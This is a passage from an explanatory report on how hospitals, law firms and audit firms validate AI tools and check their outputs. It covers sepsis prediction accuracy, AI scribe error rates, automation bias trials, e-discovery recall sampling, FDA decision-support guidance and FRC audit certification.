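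*Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (University of Michigan, 2024) describes a later study of 77,000 patients. The model looked accurate when the researchers included predictions it made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis, but by then the doctors already suspected sepsis. The first version of the model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Someone checking charts would see a high score and a sepsis diagnosis and mark the prediction correct, although the doctor had learned nothing new from it.

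The model's accuracy also varied between hospitals. Researchers tested it on more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, and University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that they looked for reasons for the variation. In figures that Patel and colleagues obtained from that team, the model did worst where sepsis was most common. Its AUC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at one where 4% did.

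The model may also have become less accurate over time. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* cites an analysis by the news site STAT that found a significant drop in the model's predictive value. The first version used fixed coefficients, so a hospital could not have avoided the drop just by watching for updates.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own past patients. It is clearly better than the first.

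| Version | AUC reported by Epic | AUC measured by hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (2018) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 at Michigan in 2021; 0.54–0.72 across nine hospitals |
| 2 (2022) | 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 across four health systems |

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of the model on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. The second version performed better than the first at every site. But with thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The threshold needed ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so Michigan would have missed many more cases if it had copied Emory's setting.

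These results also leave out some of the patients who most needed an alert. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Every site had also first trained the model on its own patients, so the study doesn't show how well the model works without that step.

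The safest way for a hospital to test such a model is to run it without showing clinicians the scores, so that the scores can't influence anyone's care. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, did this with version 2 at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital system, storing scores for 198,494 encounters. They compared the same scores with three standard definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition used for hospital quality reporting, 0.89 under the one most common in research and 0.85 under the one used for public health surveillance. A hospital that picked its definition after seeing the results could make the model look good or mediocre, so there is a strong case for choosing the definition before the test.

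By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1. Patel and colleagues also found that independent results for Epic's models for hospital readmission and end-of-life care fell below the ranges Epic had reported. Epic's model for detecting patients who are getting worse had a pooled AUC of 0.79, close to the 0.80 Epic had reported. A vendor's figures are sometimes right, but a hospital can't tell from the documentation which ones are.

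### Which hospitals test their tools?

Paige Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2025 that about 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% for bias, according to the University of Minnesota. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them than those that relied on their record vendor's. Testing was also more common at hospitals with higher margins and those in larger systems. Hospitals that buy a model have more reason to test it, because they know less about it.

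Those figures came from a 2023 survey. In the 2024 survey, 71% of hospitals with predictive AI said they had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, and 57% for bias, according to ONC's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. The gap between types of hospital was wide:

| Hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 | Tested all or most models for accuracy | Tested all or most for bias |
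|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% |
| Customers of the leading record vendor | 80% | 64% |
| Customers of other record vendors | 52% | 45% |

Testing became more common overall, but not among independent hospitals, where the share testing for accuracy was 44% in 2023.

These are hospitals' own reports, and they probably overstate how much useful testing takes place. Only about half of the hospitals responded. ONC didn't ask how they had tested or on how many patients. It also counted tests on data from "your hospital or health system", so a hospital could answer yes because of a test at a sister hospital. The results from the nine hospitals suggest that such a test may be a poor substitute for testing at the hospital itself.

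Even with money and staff, a small hospital may not have enough patients for a good test. Dutta and colleagues' study included two critical access hospitals (small, remote hospitals), which together had 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months under the definition most common in research. Measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points can take about 385 cases. At that rate, each hospital would need about three and a half years, and the vendor might well have replaced the model by then.

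In 2025, 77% of US hospitals used generative AI and 73% used it to write notes from consultations, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026). The questions about local testing in the 2023 and 2024 surveys concerned predictive models, so the 71% figure doesn't show whether anyone has compared an AI scribe's notes with recordings.

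### How lawyers already test document software

Litigation lawyers have sampled and measured the results of AI for more than a decade. Before a trial, each side must give the other the relevant documents it holds, which may mean searching millions of emails. In technology-assisted review (TAR), software predicts which documents are relevant, and lawyers read those and few of the others. A federal court in New York first approved the method in 2012, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, partly because the party using it had promised quality checks.

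The main measure is recall (doctors call it sensitivity), the share of all relevant documents that the review finds. Lawyers who guess at recall can greatly overestimate it. In a 1985 experiment that Grossman and Cormack describe, lawyers and paralegals searched documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones, but on average they had found 20%. Most of the documents they retrieved were relevant, so they couldn't tell from reading them how many others they had missed.

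To estimate what a review has missed, lawyers read a random sample of the documents the software discarded. The share of discarded documents that turn out to be relevant is called elusion. Elusion can be low even when the software has missed many of the relevant documents. In an example from Ahmadia and colleagues, a company has 500,000 documents, of which 10,000 are relevant, and the software discards 491,500. Lawyers read 1,500 of the discarded documents and find 10 relevant ones, so elusion is only 0.67%. But 0.67% of 491,500 is about 3,290 missed documents, so recall, the share of relevant documents the software found, is 67%. Because the estimate rests on just 10 documents, true recall could be from about 41% to 83%.

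The rule of three has the same weakness here. If the lawyers read 300 discarded documents and found nothing relevant, they could say with 95% confidence that less than about 1% of the discarded documents were relevant. But 1% of the 491,500 discarded documents is more than 4,900, nearly half of what they were looking for. An auditor who samples ledger entries that a screening tool didn't flag has the same problem, usually with far fewer items to find.

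The people who read the sample shouldn't know what the software decided. If they know that the software discarded every document in front of them, they may be biased, which ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, lists as one source of error. Grossman and Cormack therefore recommend a mixed sample of 400 documents chosen for disclosure, 400 that human reviewers rejected and 1,600 that the software discarded. In *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, Relativity, which makes a widely used review platform, also recommends sampling from all the documents instead of only the discarded ones, partly because government regulators often ask for recall.

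Language models now do some of this sorting, but the tests are much the same. Ahmadia and colleagues advise lawyers to write instructions for the model, test them on a random sample of about 1,000 documents before running the model on the rest, and usually test again at the end. Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which sells such a product, and Grossman and Cormack own trademarks on a TAR method. Both groups might benefit if courts trusted the software, but following their advice would also expose a product that performed badly.

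Litigators probably test document-review software because someone else can demand the results. In 2024, a federal court in California ordered disclosure of recall, the share of relevant documents found, in lawsuits over sexual assaults by Uber drivers, though it didn't set a minimum. Opposing parties don't normally ask for the error rate of a lawyer's research tool. Research tools are also harder to test for omissions, because there is no fixed set of rejected documents to sample.

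### Cost, and whether to share the work

If checking one research answer takes 20 minutes, two lawyers who each mark every answer need about 33 hours in total for 50 answers and 200 hours for 300. Many firms could spare the time for the smaller trial, at least once. The larger one would be hard to justify for a firm of four, especially if an update might make the result out of date.

The obvious solution is to share the work of testing, as has been done in document review. In 2016, the Text Retrieval Conference, run by the US standards institute NIST, tested technology-assisted review methods on 34 simulated reviews of emails from Jeb Bush's time as governor of Florida. Preparing the correct answers took six professional reviewers six weeks, according to Grossman and Cormack. Anyone could then use the collection to test a new method. But vendors don't have to take such tests, and Grossman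 and Cormack wrote that, as of 2020, very few commercial tools had been through one and no recognised body certified the tools.

Hospitals can share results without sharing patient records. The four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study each ran the same analysis on their own data and pooled only the results. Small hospitals could join such a group and contribute the few sepsis cases they have. They would learn whether the model works at hospitals like theirs, but they would still have to set their own thresholds and watch for signs that their patients differ from the group's.

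Shared testing should work better for legal research, because a state's law is the same for every firm there. A bar association or law library could write several hundred questions, keep them private so that vendors couldn't tune their products to them, and repeat the test after each major update. It would need steady funding, permission from vendors to test their products and publish the results, and people willing to mark the answers. The marking would probably be the hardest part to sustain, since the test would have to be repeated several times a year.

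A cheaper option, which wouldn't require a new institution, would be for six firms to agree on marking rules and each test 50 questions on the same version of a tool. If none of the 300 answers contained an error, the firms could support a claim that the average error rate across their combined work is below about 1%, a much lower limit than each could establish alone. Each firm's own 50 answers would still be consistent with an error rate of up to 6% in its specialty.

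## Can professionals catch errors by checking each output?

Professionals who check AI output catch many errors, but they are more likely to miss plausible ones. Reading an answer also doesn't reveal what the tool left out. In experiments, doctors often followed wrong AI advice even when they had the training and time to question it. Thorough checking can also take as much time as the tool saves.

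### Which errors can a check find?

How hard an error is to find depends on what the professional can compare the output with.

| Error | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | A memo cites a case that no court decided | Searching for the case |
| Misgrounded citation | The case exists but doesn't support the sentence | Reading the case |
| Omission | The memo leaves out the leading case | Doing the research again |
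| Wrong risk score | A sepsis model gives a low score to a patient who is about to become very ill | Often nothing, at the time |

Omissions take lawyers the longest to find, because finding them requires much of the work the lawyers hoped to avoid. An auditor who asks an AI tool to summarize board minutes has the same problem, because the auditor has to read the minutes to find out what the summary left out.

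Risk scores are harder still to check. Suppose a model gives a patient a 5% risk of sepsis and the patient develops it. The score may have been right, since one in 20 such patients should develop sepsis. Only the results for many patients can show that the scores are wrong. A doctor at the bedside can check that the blood pressure in the record belongs to this patient, and notice that the patient looks sicker than the score suggests, but can't check the 5% itself.

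AI-written clinical notes are unusual because the doctor checking them was at the consultation. A doctor who remembers it well enough can find any error in the notes, even an omission.

### Errors in AI-written clinical notes

At a National Academies workshop in April 2026, Jinoos Yazdany, a rheumatologist at the University of California, San Francisco, described a patient who had serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. They decided to stop the drug, but the AI scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus" (her slides are published in *AI in Clinical Practice*). Yazdany could correct the note because she remembered the decision, but another doctor reading it a month later would have had no reason to doubt it.

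*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports how often such errors occurred in a pilot at the University of California, Davis. Over two months in 2024, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. They found omissions in 18% of the drafts, hallucinations in 11.5%, and real information that the scribe had wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%. In 19 drafts (5.3%), they found an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. In one of the worst, which resembled Yazdany's example, the scribe wrongly wrote that the patient should continue their current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug.

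These rates are probably too low, because the physicians could report only the errors they noticed. They were also volunteers, and most rated fewer notes than the project team asked for.

According to the vendor's data, the physicians changed 9% of the words in the typical note and left 143 of 960 notes (14.9%) exactly as the scribe wrote them. They had found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they rated, so a careful reader could have left many notes unchanged. The differences between physicians are more worrying. One changed 2% of the words on average and another 69%, which is hard to explain by writing style alone. Editing also varied in *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 141 British GPs who use scribes, where 41% said they correct nearly all their notes and 16% said they correct a tenth or fewer.

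Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found a higher error rate in *One note in three*, a test that put the same 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, producing 565 notes. One AI model searched the notes for possible errors, and a panel of models then tried to refute each one. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. The scribes received no patient records, which a hospital's system might supply. Excluding the invented names, sexes and dates that a record could have prevented, the rate was 24.8%.

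Some of the errors would be obvious to the doctor who held the consultation, such as the physical examinations that two of the scribes recorded for telephone consultations. Others are easier to miss. One scribe recorded nifedipine, a blood pressure drug, instead of the ibuprofen a patient took for menstrual cramps. Another halved a dose of paracetamol. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed that note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

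The 31.3% figure depends heavily on what the panel counted as an error. When Fox and colleagues gave the same model a lenient instruction instead of a strict one on a sample of the notes, the share of possible errors it confirmed rose from 9% to 79%. The share of sampled notes containing an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard. An independent clinician agreed with all 12 confirmed errors they reviewed, but also thought four that the panel had rejected were real. As with legal tools, a buyer can't compare error rates that vendors measured in different ways.

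Doctors' own notes contain errors too. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a Veterans Health Administration study in which 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of the same five visits. Thirty raters who didn't know who had written the notes scored the human ones higher in every case. But the clinicians were writing for a study and probably took more care than they would at the end of a long clinic. A companion paper by Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared 98 reference notes from two public collections with the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. This standard is very strict, since doctors leave some details out on purpose.

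It is unclear how many patients these errors harm. *AI Scribes in Health Care*, a 2025 editorial by Leung, Coristine and Benis, pointed out that nobody was systematically collecting data on this harm.

An error that the doctor misses can spread. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers added AI-written content to older hospital records and had language models summarise them. Tentative diagnoses that the records didn't support passed into the summaries. The added content was synthetic, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in hospitals. But it suggests that the doctor who signs the note has the best, and perhaps the last good, chance of catching the error.

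### What doctors do with wrong advice

A 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan tested whether training protects doctors against a chatbot's mistakes (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, conventional resources or both. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

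The physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference averaged 14 percentage points across all six cases (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). If the planted errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

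The trial compared bad advice with good advice, so it doesn't show that the doctors would have done better with no AI. A tool that is wrong in half its cases would also be unusually bad. But the doctors had about 12 minutes per case, probably more than many have in a clinic, and they had just learned that chatbots make mistakes.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that produced a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, alongside ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten of these AI ratings were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

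| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The study was artificial, since the researchers invented the suggestions and made 30% of the later ones wrong. In practice, radiologists might learn to distrust a tool that poor. But they might also trust a better tool more and be less prepared for its rare mistakes.

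Doctors can also err by ignoring good advice. In a 2024 trial of 50 physicians, those with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it (*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*). Telling doctors to trust AI less wouldn't solve the problem, because they need to be able to tell which answers are wrong.

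Doctors can sometimes catch errors by checking each output. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes six physicians who worked from AI drafts of discharge notes. One of 50 audited drafts recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed the error, but the least experienced left it in. The audit also found six omissions, but the same physicians left out the same items 58% of the time when they wrote the notes by hand, so some omissions evidently matter little.

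Review also helped with notes made by older speech recognition software. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a study in which human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. This is strong evidence that checking is worthwhile, but speech recognition errors may be easier to catch, because a misheard word often produces nonsense, while a language model usually writes a sentence that makes sense even when it is wrong.

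Doctors seem to find obvious errors more easily than subtle ones. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) reports that when clinicians could choose whether to use AI drafts of replies to patients, the drafts they used had 60% fewer errors (0.27 per draft instead of 0.69). But a larger share of the errors in those drafts involved clinical reasoning, such as failing to tell a patient when to seek urgent care. An AI system counted the errors, so the figures may not be exact.

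In the real-world trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers could hardly tell the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment from the notes of doctors who didn't. This suggests that the doctors weren't copying the AI wholesale, but it doesn't show that they catch errors. Nobody had planted any errors, and a doctor who accepted one wrong assessment in fifty would barely affect the comparison.

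### Do explanations help?

Having an AI tool show its reasons may help professionals catch some errors. A doctor who sees that a program based a diagnosis of pneumonia on a patch of the X-ray outside the lungs should know to ignore the diagnosis. But explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. A fluent explanation may make a wrong answer look better supported.

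The same review reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. That helps explain why a link to a source is usually more useful than an explanation, since the source gives the professional something outside the tool to compare the answer with.

These experiments all tested doctors. Lawyers often have hours instead of minutes, and they can compare each citation with the ruling. Lawyers who filed invented cases could have caught them with a search, and rarely needed better judgment to do so. Misgrounded citations, which cite a real case that doesn't support the claim, are closer to the mammograms, because a lawyer who has just read the tool's confident sentence may search the ruling for words that fit it. Reading the passage first would probably help.

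Auditors can compare a flagged journal entry with an invoice or a contract. But when the tool also drafts an innocent explanation for the entry, a busy auditor might accept that explanation instead of asking for the invoice.

### Can a second AI do the checking?

Some vendors and hospitals use one language model to check another's notes. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox and colleagues tested how well this works on 500 pairs of notes that were identical except for an error in one of them. They tried eight designs for having a model score the notes against the transcript, and counted how often the model gave the flawed note the lower score. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

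The models scored the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time when the error was something added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission. The researchers attribute the difference to omissions leaving no text for the model to examine. Rewording the instructions and taking votes didn't produce a usable check.

Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Even so, the more sensitive version caught only 37% of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6% of complete notes. The study didn't test this method on doctors, but a doctor could easily copy it by jotting down, before reading the draft, the three or four things that must be in it, such as a drug they have just stopped.

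*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second check adds safety only if it fails on different cases from the first. Suppose an AI scribe makes an important error in 10% of notes, and the checker misses 10% of important errors. If the checker is equally likely to miss every kind of error, 1% of notes will still contain one. If the scribe makes only the kinds of errors the checker misses, the figure stays at 10%. Two products built on the same underlying model seem likely to share some weaknesses, so a buyer should ask which model the checker uses.

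A doctor who reads the AI's diagnosis before thinking about the case is more likely to repeat the AI's mistakes. Forming a view first should make the two opinions more independent, but it takes more time and may not help. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a trial in which cognitive forcing, which makes people stop and reconsider their first diagnosis, failed to reduce medical students' errors.

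### The FDA's independent-review rule

US law treats a doctor's ability to check software as a reason not to regulate it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is non-binding guidance, explains the four conditions that exempt software must meet:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test instruments, or patterns such as a heart trace.
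- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- Its maker intends the professional to be able to "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

Aidoc's software for finding bleeds fails the first condition because it analyzes scans. Software that suggests several treatments based on a patient's record and a published guideline could meet all four. The FDA doesn't review the accuracy of exempt software before hospitals use it, so the doctor's review partly replaces the regulator's.

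The FDA issued the guidance on January 6, 2026 and replaced it with a revised version on January 29. It now says it won't enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Its examples include software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics, and software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease. The FDA would regulate the heart disease software if it predicted a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours.

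Urgency matters because a doctor in a hurry can't review much. The FDA used to deal with urgent decisions under the third condition and now does so mainly under the fourth, but it still hasn't said how urgent a decision must be to count, as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out. The FDA will also consider how automated the software is, according to the National Law Review.

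For software to meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, the intended patients, the required inputs and, in plain language, how the developer built and validated the algorithm. The law firm Frier Levitt lists these items in its summary of the guidance. Model cards contain much of this information. It helps a doctor decide whether to use the software, but it is much less help in judging whether a particular recommendation is right for a particular patient, which the law assumes the doctor can do.

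The law also depends on what the maker intends to let doctors do, not on what they actually do. The physicians in the Pakistani trial could have checked every recommendation against conventional resources, but the planted errors still lowered their scores. Giving doctors the means to review a recommendation evidently doesn't guarantee that they will catch a bad one.

In the rule's defence, it excludes many of the tools that are hardest to check, including those that read images and those used in emergencies. The trials tested a general chatbot and made-up mammogram ratings, so they are weak evidence about software designed to meet the FDA's conditions. If a program quotes a guideline and lists the three lab results it applied the guideline to, a doctor can check both in a minute or two.

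The assumption therefore seems reasonable for software that applies a published rule to a few facts. It seems weak for a model that has learned patterns from thousands of records, because the doctor has no rule to look up. The FDA could ask developers of such models for direct evidence. For example, a developer could plant wrong recommendations in a trial with ordinary clinicians and report how many the clinicians rejected.

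### When checking costs more than the tool saves

Rebecca Andrews, a physician at UConn Health, argued in a comment on the Veterans study that checking cancels out the time saved: "That saved time has now been replaced with the time that's required to review" (TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*). Her examples show why a quick look isn't enough. In one, a patient said she could try to eat more meat for protein, and the AI scribe recorded that she was a vegetarian.

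The time a tool saves on one task is:

time saved = D − (R + C + p × F)

The tool saves time on average only if D is greater than R + C + pF, where D is the time the task takes without the tool, R is the time to run the tool, C is the time to check its output, p is the share of outputs that need correcting, and F is the time to correct one.

Suppose a legal memo would take three hours to research and write without an AI tool. The tool takes 10 minutes to run and cites 20 cases, and the lawyer spends six minutes reading the relevant part of each. Corrections take 10 minutes on average. The lawyer spends 140 minutes in total and saves 40. If they also spend an hour searching for cases the tool missed, they lose 20 minutes. Whether the tool is worth using therefore depends largely on whether the lawyer has to look for omissions.

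Checking AI-drafted clinical notes can also use up the time the tool saves. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians took 4.5 minutes on average to edit each AI draft. If using the tool took no other time, a doctor who normally writes a note in eight minutes would save 3.5 minutes, but one who normally takes three would lose 1.5. One of the 17 Canadian family doctors interviewed for *Physicians’ Lived Experiences with AI Scribes* (Huang, Jelich and colleagues, 2025) doesn't use an AI scribe for routine visits, because clicking through a template takes "no time". Others said that reviewing and correcting notes limited the time they saved.

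AI drafts save clinicians little time on replies to patients. Clinicians at NYU saved about 20 seconds per message, or 7%, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. Another 20 seconds of checking would cancel that saving. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covered 35 studies of AI drafts and found that time savings were inconsistent and that clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports that a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations concluded that drafts could sometimes add editing work.

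Faster ways of correcting drafts can introduce new errors. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, had nine ophthalmologists answer 144 questions about cataract surgery. Telling the AI what to change took the doctors less effort than editing the text themselves, but it was less precise and introduced errors.

The reply to Andrews's argument is that many tasks are much quicker to check than to do. Finding a case that supports an argument may take an afternoon, but reading the key passage takes minutes. Professionals would also have done some of the checking anyway, since a lawyer who found the 20 cases by hand would still have had to read them.

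Professionals can catch errors in what a tool wrote by checking each output. This doesn't work for omissions, because finding them means doing the task again, or for risk scores that nobody can check at the time. So a tool saves the most time when its answer is easy to compare with a source and a missing item would do little harm. That makes it better suited to brainstorming arguments than to surveying every state's law.

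Studies of the time AI saves can also mislead, because they include only the checking people happened to do. A doctor who signs notes without reading them will show large time savings. A hospital that wants to promise both shorter hours and careful review needs to measure how much time the tool saves when doctors review its notes carefully.

The more accurate a tool is, the longer it takes to find each error by checking. Suppose it takes 10 seconds to check a drug dose in a note. If one dose in 200 is wrong, a doctor who catches every error spends about 33 minutes checking for each one found. If one in 10,000 is wrong, it takes about 28 hours. Even 28 hours may be worth it for a drug where a wrong dose could kill, but 33 minutes is too long to spend finding a misspelling in the name of a patient's employer. After thousands of correct doses, the doctor may well also have stopped reading closely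 enough to notice a wrong one.

It therefore makes sense to spend the most time where errors are both common and dangerous. In the three scribes that Fox and colleagues tested, the largest group of errors concerned allergies and medication. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians often revise names, doses and details of tests. But a doctor who checks only these details would miss an error like the invented specialist referral that one of the Canadian doctors found. Medical regulators also don't limit the duty of accuracy to the riskiest lines.

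The formula also leaves out what people learn by doing the work. Yazdany uses a scribe but never its draft of the assessment and plan, the part of the note where the doctor states what is wrong and what to do about it. She explained in her slides that writing that part is a way for her to think the case through.

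## How do audit firms check AI tools, and how would an auditor's reliance be judged?

In a large audit firm, a central team tests an AI tool and approves it for use, which the firms call certification. The auditors who then use the tool check the data they put in and the results. If an audit goes wrong, regulators can sanction both the firm and the partner who signed the audit report.

### Who checks what

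The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), described this division of labour in *AI in audit* (2025), its guidance on what firms should record about their tools.

| | Central team | Auditors on the job |
|---|---|---|
| Suitability | Sets the conditions for using the tool | Check that this client meets them |
| Data | Records where the training and test data came from | Check that the client's data are complete and accurate |
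| Performance | Tests the tool and records why the firm trusts it | Investigate the results |
| Version | Keeps a list of approved versions | Record the version used, unless the software allows only the latest one |
| Interpretation | Provides training and guidance | Record how the output affected their conclusions or further work |

The FRC illustrates the auditors' part with an invented audit of a retailer. The firm's tool uses an AI model to find journal entries that are unusual for that company. It also applies fixed rules, because the model would treat entries to odd accounts as normal if someone posted to the same ones every month. The tool flags some entries because their values are unusual for their description and posting time.

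The auditors investigate and find that the values are correct. They then realise that other entries with the same description, which the tool treated as normal, may be the unusual ones. They examine those too and find that the transactions are genuine but someone recorded the descriptions wrongly.

The central team couldn't have found this problem, because it was in one client's data. The auditors asked why the tool had flagged those entries, and so learned something about what it had missed without redoing its work. A real team close to a deadline might well have stopped once the flagged entries turned out to be fine.

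### What the six largest firms were doing in 2024

In June 2025 the FRC published its *Thematic Review* of certification at BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC. Most of its evidence dates from spring and summer 2024, when, according to the review, the firms used generative AI only for assistants such as chatbots, not for gathering audit evidence. The FRC relied on the firms' answers, their documents and a small sample of tools, so the review shows what procedures the firms had, not how accurate their tools were.

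All six firms tested tools before releasing them, for example by comparing a tool's output with the expected result or by reading its code. But some older tools had never gone through formal certification, though the firms said they had tested them at the time. Some firms also exempted tools that only a few teams used.

The weaknesses mostly concerned what happened after the test:

- Only two firms recorded a tool's limitations in the certification template. Others said they put them in training and guidance.
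- Only one firm required recertification at least every three years. Most recertified a tool when it changed, and typically relied on the person in charge of the tool to notice.
- None formally measured how its tools affected audit quality. What they did monitor was mainly how many teams used the popular tools, typically for licensing.

The missing measurement seems the most serious of these. Without it, a firm could use a tool on hundreds of audits and not know whether auditors were finding more or fewer misstatements. The three-year limit is useful for stable software, but a vendor may change a language model several times in that period, so a firm needs to know about each change when it happens.

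Auditors also write data routines for individual clients, in programming languages such as Python. Their own team has to check these routines, and most of the firms had a form for recording the check. The FRC found that the wording of some forms suggested they were optional. Checking has probably become more important since 2024, because an auditor with little programming experience can now have a chatbot write a routine in minutes.

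The firms acknowledged that their existing processes might not cover the risks of AI, and they were planning changes. The FRC urged them to make those changes as soon as possible. It hasn't published a second review showing whether they did.

### Three ways an AI tool can damage an audit

In March 2026 the FRC published *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* for the central teams that build and approve tools. Agentic AI means systems that carry out several steps towards a goal with some autonomy. The guidance divides the risks to audit quality into three kinds.

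**Deficient output** is output that is wrong or incomplete. The model may invent, omit or distort information, reason badly or contradict itself. The instructions may also be at fault. In one of the FRC's examples, an auditor asks a tool to assess a company's financial controls one by one and then combine the results. Nobody tells it to look for weaknesses that several controls share, so its overall assessment may be too favourable even if it judged each control correctly.

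Errors can also build up in a system with many steps. If each of five steps is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, all five will be right only about 90% of the time. The FRC warns that small errors can grow as later steps process them, and that information can become distorted even when every component works as it should.

**Misuse of output** happens when the output is right but the auditor draws the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose a tool searches contracts for leases and summarises the lease clauses. An auditor who mistakes this for a summary of the whole contract may do no further work and miss another obligation that belongs in the accounts.

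**Non-compliant methodology** means that the firm's own instructions permit an approach that doesn't meet auditing standards, so an audit can fall short even when the tool works and the auditor follows the instructions. The FRC thinks AI may make this more likely. A tool might examine every transaction instead of a sample but provide weaker evidence about each one, and there may be no numerical way to compare the two approaches. Someone then has to judge how much the new evidence is worth, and a firm that has paid for the tool has a reason to overvalue that evidence.

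### Four safeguards, and how they trade off

The FRC's four safeguards against deficient output are good design, certification, staff education and governance, and human review. To design a tool well, a firm can, for example, split a task into smaller steps, make the model cite its sources, or have a second model review the first model's output. Governance includes deciding whether auditors may write their own instructions to the model or must choose from a library of tested ones.

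Human review requires a reviewer who can recognise a bad answer, and some auditors may not be able to. An advisory group to the US audit regulator heard that some auditors lack skills in technology, data analysis and AI, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB posts technology in audit recommendations*.

The FRC accepts that a less extensive review of a tool's output may be appropriate if the tool consistently does well in testing and staff know how to use it. If auditors write their own instructions for the tool, the firm's central tests are weaker evidence of how it will perform, and more review may be needed. So UK auditors, like American lawyers under the ABA's opinion, may sometimes check output less because someone has validated the tool.

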